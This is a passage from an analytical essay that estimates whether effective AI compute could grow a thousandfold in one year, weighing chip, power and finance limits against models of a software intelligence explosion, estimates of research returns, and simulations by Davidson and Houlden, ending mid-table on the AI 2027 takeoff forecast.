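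The speed-up needed for a thousandfold year depends heavily on how fast software efficiency improves, which is uncertain. If compute grows 5x a year, the low and high ends of Ho's 80% range for software imply total growth of 10x and 250x a year. A thousandfold year would then require fitting 3 years of ordinary progress into one at the low end, but only 1.25 years at the high end.

Much of the dispute over 1,000x is therefore about which baseline to use for an ordinary year's growth. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical pace, as METR estimates, its effective compute is growing 100x a year on a 10x baseline but about 2,000x on a 45x baseline, which already exceeds a thousandfold. It is inconsistent to use the 45x baseline to show that a thousandfold gain is near and then describe that gain as three years of progress, which is true only on the 10x baseline.

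### Adding chips within a year

A 1,000-fold gain in one year would require training compute to grow about 333-fold if software improves by an ordinary 3x, and 100-fold even if ordinary software progress is 10x. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6x over the latest year that Epoch AI has measured.

Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors in the leading AI chips, said in June that customers wanted more than it could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October it announced another factory in Taiwan, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). The building for a second factory in Arizona is finished, but TSMC is still installing equipment and expects production only in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account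 of the company's October earnings call. The same account gives TSMC's planned investment for 2026 as $60–64 billion. Analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Processor supply has more room to grow. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone makers for more. But extra processors would be of little use without more memory, and those four companies were already taking nearly all high-bandwidth memory by late 2025.

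Output can still jump for a short time. The total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Four such quarters in a row would be a 16-fold increase, far below 100-fold. Part of the jump also came from a switch to a more powerful chip.

The chips also need a data centre to run in, and one that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, the shortest being for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI assumes that the first machines are switched on about 150 days after the roof is finished. Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data centre. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have about two and a half times as much computing power by January 2028.

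Power would run short as well. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Multiplying its computing power by 100 would take about 140 gigawatts, after allowing for a year's normal improvement in chips. All US AI data centres together will need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts at about 5% of average US generation. OpenAI alone would therefore need almost a quarter of the country's electricity for a 100-fold increase, and about four-fifths for a 333-fold increase.

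Finance sets a similar limit. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. A hundred times as much compute would cost about $2.7 trillion a year, even after the usual fall in chip prices. The largest cloud companies together expect to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and are still not buying enough to meet demand.

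Even the leading companies' current compute growth is partly temporary, because it depends on their taking a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, and continuing to grow 4x a year would require total investment to more than double annually, from around $1 trillion.

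### Moving existing chips into training

A company can make a one-time increase in training compute by moving chips from other work. The growth of reinforcement learning was a similar one-time gain, because while it used a tiny share of training compute, developers could scale it up much faster than their chip supply grew. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share. It now uses more than half, though METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete show no slowdown yet.

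A company could also train models on chips it now uses to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Assuming final runs take a fifth of research compute, or a tenth of the total, moving half of the customer compute and half of the experiment compute into final runs would raise their share from 10% to 55%, a gain of 5.5x. Combined with 4x from new chips and 3x from software, that makes 66x for the year.

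Stopping all other work would raise the total to 120x, but the company would then have no revenue from its models and could not run the experiments needed to find the software improvements that the calculation assumes. Turning customers away is also becoming harder, because demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3–4x.

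The last way for a company to get more compute is to use other companies' chips. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. In an extreme case, if OpenAI, which has about an eighth of the world's AI compute, took over all the rest and used everything for one training run, its training compute would rise about 80-fold, or about 200-fold with a year's growth in the world's supply. The 200-fold increase would be enough for a thousandfold gain if ordinary software progress is 10x a year, but not if it is 3x.

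## When automated research speeds itself up

New chips could supply only a small part of a thousandfold gain within a year, so most of it would have to come from software. People who expect such a gain usually have a software intelligence explosion in mind. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument for one in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

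### The feedback argument

The argument assumes that AI has fully automated research, which today's systems have not done. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan, Winter and colleagues tentatively project that, if the recent trend in task length continues, AI will handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

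The next premise is that better software gives a company more AI researchers, or better ones, without new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers today, allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number models produced on one set of research tasks, about 500,000 in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. If a software improvement halved the computation per token, the same chips could run the equivalent of 40 million researchers.

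That calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. This would delay the feedback loop but not prevent it, because halving the cost of running AI doubles the workforce whatever its initial size.

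The remaining premise is that the added research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used up easy ones such as removing duplicated text from the training data. Eth and Davidson give a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers running by then need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles.

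If each doubling of efficiency takes only 50% more work than the last, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away they are.

### The growth model

Economists describe this contest with the semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on research effort and each advance makes the next one harder to find. For AI software, the equation is:

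dS/dt = c × W^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. W is the amount of research under way, counted in full-time researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant that sets the units.

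Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, g:

g = c × W^λ × S^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays fixed, g falls as S rises, because ideas get harder to find. Steady growth requires W^λ to rise as fast as S^β, so each doubling of the workforce supports λ/β doublings of software efficiency. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. The usual definition of r counts doublings of cumulative research rather than of the current workforce, but under steady growth the two rise at the same rate.

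Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce is proportional to software efficiency. W then equals k × S, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

g = c × k^λ × S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work, which means setting λ to 1. Then β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

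Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes 32 times as efficient in 300 days, but a thousandfold gain takes more than four years. If r is 3, each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 19, 12, 7.5 and 4.7 days. Ten doublings, a gain of slightly more than 1,000x, take 80 days.

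| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a 1,000x software gain, if the first doubling takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.4 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 80 days |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 76 days |

Over a single year, it makes little difference whether r is just above or just below 1, and the initial doubling time matters at least as much as r. Eth and Davidson guess that automation would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months, so 30 days is the fast end of that range. An initial doubling time of 60 days would double every time in the table, and a thousandfold gain with r at 1.2 would take slightly more than a year. With r at exactly 1 and no initial speed-up, software would keep doubling every six months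 and improve only fourfold in the year.

λ also affects how quickly progress accelerates, even if r stays the same. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. They take today's rate of software progress to be one doubling every 4.5 months and calculate that it would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any of one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times the effort gives 30 times the speed, which implies a λ of about 0.74. With that value and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years. Neither estimate includes the initial jump in speed from a much larger workforce.

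Eth and Davidson justify the equation by analogy with other technologies. In industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Across the economy, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades while output per person has grown exponentially at a slower rate, as the model predicts. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than a workforce that doubles every month.

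The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each round of feedback takes a fixed amount of time, progress cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements become. And the equation leaves out compute for experiments, which would stay scarce while the number of AI researchers grew.

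### Estimating r from past research

Human research should follow the same equation, so Eth and Davidson can estimate r before AI automates any of it. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Their roughest estimate covers algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. This gives an estimate of 4 for r, which they say to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

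For fields closer to AI, they rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The estimate for language models is a later one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
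| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and image recognition extend below it. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort crudely, by counting the people who have published in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work contributes to progress. If the number of people left out grew faster than the number counted, research effort grew faster than measured, and the estimate of r is too high.

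Another problem is that existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. Nobody has shown that research effort improves both at the same rate. More efficient training does let a company train a smarter model, but Chan and colleagues describe their own method of converting smarter models into an equivalent number of researchers as potentially questionable.

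Eth and Davidson think better post-training and faster ways of running models might raise r above the historical figures by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might raise it by another factor of two. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then halve both ends, to 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more chips for their experiments and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not. These adjustments are judgements, and a factor of two is enough to move most of the estimates in the table across the threshold.

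Davidson and Houlden's simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* use a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli, who surveyed the published estimates, says these figures are based on computer vision. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the doubling-time rule gives a thousandfold software gain in eleven weeks at the top of their range and in 1,500 years at the bottom.

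High returns to research do not cause explosive growth on their own. Davidson earlier estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, well above most of the estimates for software. Hardware still did not improve explosively, because better chips help engineers design the next generation but don't replace them. If AI research were fully automated, each improvement would directly enlarge the research workforce.

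The value of r will also change over time. At the physical limit of what a given stock of chips can do, more research would achieve nothing and r would be zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the first fully automated researchers to be close to that limit, since humans are probably not close to the best possible thinkers. They add that if automation arrives soon, r will have had less time to fall, which makes an explosion more likely.

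### Algorithms that need large scale

The main objection to these measurements is that they come from years when training compute grew enormously. If some of the efficiency gains depended on that growth, research on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less, and the historical estimates of r would be too high.

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that helps small models little but has become important in large ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, has helped models of every size.

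Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much of past progress depended on scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small Transformers, the design nearly all current language models use, and small LSTMs, an older language model design that reads text one token at a time. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions.

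The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023, where switching from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

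In total, they account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and all the other changes except the Transformer together contributed 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the gain therefore came from the Transformer and the better balance, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

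A hypothetical case in the paper shows how this could distort r. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year without changing its methods. Its models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM trained on the same compute, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would credit the company's researchers with progress that came entirely from buying chips.

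Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how quickly efficiency would have grown on fixed compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the scale of actual training runs, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Because r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, the same correction would cut the language-model estimate of r from 1.9 to slightly below 1. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to Transformers, and without it the doubling time would be much longer.

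This is a serious objection, but the size of the correction is uncertain. The factor of 352 comes from extrapolating trends in tiny models to runs many thousands of times larger, and it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never put the same work into LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better at large scale. The correction also overlaps with one Eth and Davidson had already made. They expected lower returns on fixed hardware partly because researchers had been picking the easiest new ideas at each new scale, so halving their range of 0.5 to 2 would count that effect twice.

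Other evidence suggests that progress depended on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They credit "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, with a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, with one giving a saving of 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, since developers can't reward a model's successes until it sometimes succeeds, but nobody has measured how much it does.

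But scale-dependence doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely. If new algorithms become useful only above certain sizes, an explosion that begins with very large training runs could use many ideas that wouldn't have helped smaller ones. Past progress would then be weak evidence for or against an explosion. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes, but it considers some of the estimates behind earlier analyses of an explosion too conservative.

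### The retraining test

In a November 2026 reply to the objection, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate r but argues that the effect is probably small, and proposes a way to measure it. All the numbers in Davidson's example are invented for illustration.

A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains another with new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. To measure the gain from the new methods, it calculates how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10^26 operations, the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient, which Davidson rounds to 3.

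That comparison is made at the larger scale, where some of the new methods work better. To correct for this, the company would train another model with the 2026 methods but only the old amount of compute, 10^25 operations. It would then calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match this smaller model. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5x.

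Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new methods with ones only a few months old. Compute grows little in that time, so its growth can't inflate the measured gain by much. If the guess is right, this is a good defence of companies' internal estimates. It is less helpful for the published estimates of r for language models, which rely on data from years when training compute grew by several orders of magnitude.

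If r is slightly above 1, even a small correction could bring it below 1. The value of r depends on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3. If a company had measured r at 1.2, a correction of that size would reduce it to about 0.9. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of the true value of r.

The test could understate progress, because researchers whose compute was fixed would have looked for methods that suited the smaller scale. It could also overstate progress, because the company had more chips for experiments in 2026, which may have helped it find its new methods. Still, the test would be far better evidence than extrapolating from models with 29 million parameters. In Davidson's example, the extra training run would use a third as much compute as the new model. Davidson wants AI companies to publish such measurements,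 and Ho and Whitfill consider experiments the best way to improve the evidence.

### Efficiency and capability

The model also assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one, and measuring r more accurately would not fix this weakness. Tadepalli points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

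*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) divides AI progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of all research tasks that it can perform. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit how far research output can rise. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and compute for running it is unlimited. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task cannot make up for less on another, research output can rise at most tenfold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, which allows some substitution between tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Either way, output stops growing unless AI learns to do more of the tasks.

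If only capability improves, a company can hand more tasks to AI but has no additional AI labour, so it must spread the same compute more thinly. Total output cannot exceed what the human researchers and the existing AI workforce could produce together, so growth eventually slows as ideas get harder to find.

Each part has its own condition:

r_E = g_E / g_R > 1

r_C = g_H / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_H is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is 0 if extra work on one task cannot make up for less work on another, and it rises as substitution becomes easier. The efficiency condition is again that r must be above 1, but efficiency now means the efficiency of running AI. The capability condition is easier to meet when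 σ is high, because the remaining human tasks then slow research less.

Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022, or 0.86 in logarithmic terms. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency growth is 0.92 on the same scale, so r_E is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep growth from slowing.

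Capability is harder to measure, because no one has a complete list of research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. With σ at 0.61, these figures give an r_C of 3.45, well above the threshold. Using the latest doubling time, about three and a half months, would raise r_C further but wouldn't help much, because efficiency is the tighter constraint.

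All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency growth alone prevented an explosion. Only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on historical data that may not describe current AI development.

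The central estimate of r_E depends on which measurements of efficiency go into it. From the work by Gundlach and colleagues, one of his four sources, Tadepalli takes only the gains that do not depend on scale, which are just 0.09 a year. This figure excludes all gains from the Transformer, even its advantage in small training runs, so it is a stricter correction than Davidson's retraining test. Leaving this source out would raise r_E to about 1.26. But growing compute has probably inflated another of the sources, the decade-long trend in pretraining efficiency.

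The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. Dividing those rates by the growth in staff would give a much higher r_E, between about 2.6 and 7.9. But prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and companies spend more on training to improve small models. On a fixed stock of chips, hardware would not get cheaper, and extra training would take compute away from other uses.

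Humans always do some of the tasks in Tadepalli's model, so it does not cover full automation, but an explosion can still begin. If AI could do every task, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, which held in 56% of the random combinations. The model also gives no special role to AI systems with better research judgement than any human, though some forecasters expect such systems to be a major source of acceleration. Compute in the model is used only to run AI researchers, so the model cannot test whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop them.

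## How models arrive at 1,000x in a year

With a fixed stock of chips, a thousandfold gain in a year requires software efficiency to double about ten times. The required starting pace depends on the normal doubling time and on r, the returns to software research.

Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, doubling every 7.6 months. If r is 1, all doublings take equally long. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings, so reaching it in a year requires one every 1.2 months, which is 7.6 / 1.2 = 6.3 times as fast as normal.

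If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(1/1.2 − 1) = 0.89 times as long as the one before. All ten take 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + … = 6.28 times as long as the first, so to fit them in a year, the first can last 12 / 6.28 = 1.9 months. Progress has to start at only 4 times the normal speed and reaches 11 times normal by the tenth doubling.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and all ten doublings together take 53 times as long as the first. To fit them into a year, the company would have to complete the first doubling in about a week, 34 times as fast as normal.

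| r | Required initial speed-up, simple rule | Required initial speed-up, weaker feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 11,000x | 37x |
| 0.7 | 34x | 9.7x |
| 1.0 | 6.3x | 6.3x |
| 1.2 | 4.0x | 5.4x |
| 3.6 | 1.6x | 3.5x |

The simple rule assumes twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast. The last column assumes they make progress only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and share chips for experiments. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Compared with the simple rule, progress accelerates less when r is above 1 and slows down less when r is below 1, so r matters much less.

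Both columns assume that r stays constant, that the speed-up arrives all at once, and that every improvement helps research immediately. Holding r constant makes little difference here. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over eleven orders of magnitude of improvement, the required speed-up rises from 5.4x to 5.8x. The baseline growth rate matters more. If software efficiency normally grows 10x a year rather than 3x, every number in the table falls by about half.

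### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Whether automation would deliver a speed-up of this size is the main question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The simulation behind its estimates is a loop of four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

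The exponent p measures how much faster progress becomes when the AI workforce doubles. The last column of the table above uses a p of 0.3, which is 0.6 multiplied by 0.5. The 0.6 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the 0.5 is the share of software progress that Davidson and Houlden attribute to research labour rather than to compute for experiments.

The loop starts from a normal doubling time of three months, compared with 7.6 months in the hand calculation. Part of the difference comes from including post-training, which shortens the doubling time for training efficiency to about six months. The rest comes from how the simulation measures software, which it counts as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. More efficient training also makes each researcher smarter, so software measured this way doubles faster than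 training efficiency does.

Davidson and Houlden ran the loop many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude left before the limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All the distributions except the one for the limit are log-uniform, so an initial speed-up between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x.

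The median r comes from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which adjustments raise to 4 and then lower to 1.2. Davidson later found a reason to think 1.2 might be too high. The chosen medians imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes AI researchers smart enough to work about four times as fast. A separate calculation, using a survey of researchers at AI companies and Greenblatt's estimates of how ability grows with compute, found a speedup of only 2.2 times.

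### The initial speed-up

Five AI researchers had already answered survey questions about full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it, with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. Their guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. Software accounts for half of progress, so Davidson and Houlden doubled the 5x to get 10x for software. When the same five estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28x.

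Another estimate starts from the opposite question of how much researchers would slow down with less compute. If a company has many more researchers but no more chips, each researcher has less compute. Poll answers about the resulting slowdown led to an estimate of 21x.

The growth equation gives 15x. Researchers who think 30 times as fast multiply progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many of them multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. The second exponent is lower to allow for duplicated work. Both exponents are assumptions, so this estimate is no better founded than the others.

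Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8x, below all of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

### How far software could improve

The simulation also needs a limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit in two stages, using human learning as the midpoint.

If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person uses about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers train the first fully automated researchers with 10^28 operations. That would make AI training four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

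They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000x |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3–10x |
| Better-prepared material | 3–300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100x |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10x |
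| Better learning algorithms | 3–30x |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10x |

The large first entry comes from applying a scaling rule for language models, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, to the brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Under the rule, that is far too little data for its size, though nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

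The low ends of the ranges multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Historical gains are much smaller. The largest well-supported gain Davidson and Houlden found was a roughly 100-fold reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-2. But there may be less room to reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance than to improve performance with the same compute.

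One reader asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3–30x rather than 300x or three million. Davidson conceded that this part was especially ungrounded and that the real uncertainty about the limit is far wider than the simulated range. Another reader thought the cut from fourteen orders of magnitude to ten was unnecessary, so Davidson raised the upper bound on improvement beyond human learning from ten orders of magnitude to sixteen and reran the simulation. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of making three years of progress barely changed. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, and even the lowest simulated limit allows six.

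The limit still affects speed, because r falls as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2 when software is eleven orders of magnitude below the limit, it drops below 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude of improvement. In a run with the median inputs, progress therefore stops accelerating well before a thousandfold gain, although it is still much faster than normal.

### A 60% chance, mostly from one input

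These are the simulation's results, in years of total AI progress at the recent rate:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Their assumptions are not exactly consistent. Three years of total progress should amount to 1,000x, but the equivalent six years of software progress would give 4,096x if training efficiency doubles every six months.

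The initial speed-ups alone come surprisingly close to predicting the one-year results. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as normal on average, and 60% of the initial speed-ups are above six if they follow a log-uniform distribution from 2x to 32x. Ten years of total progress requires a speed-up of 20x, and 17% are above that. So over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, and the assumed initial speed-up largely determines the answer.

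The shortcut underestimates the probability for shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 18x. Only 21% of initial speed-ups exceed that, but the simulation gives a 41% probability of progress that fast. Acceleration affects how sudden the gain is much more than whether it happens within a year.

Assuming an initial speed-up between 2x and 8x, the same shortcut gives a probability of about 20% instead of 60%. The evidence against that narrower range comes mostly from a few researchers' answers to hypothetical questions. Computer simulation helps work out what those answers imply but doesn't make them more reliable.

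The 60% also applies only if full automation has happened. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand its new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. They also assume that effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in the past.

Holding compute constant, by contrast, could make a model understate the speed of an explosion. Davidson thinks normal growth in chips could make the slower, later part two to three times as fast, without adding much to the explosion's total size.

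Davidson and Houlden tested two variations. In one, the company has to train new models from scratch, so it uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. This changed the results by at most two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose to 32%. That increase probably comes from higher values for r and for the distance to the limit. They had lowered both in the main version to allow for progress before full automation.

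They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". They still stand by the broad finding that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as normal and might be more than ten times as fast. They expect progress thirty times as fast only with a major change in how AI works.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing humans within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind it, defines four milestones. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without more chips, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up that work.

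| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Speed-up of software research | Median calendar time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5x | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250x | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence in every cognitive task | | 2,000x | |

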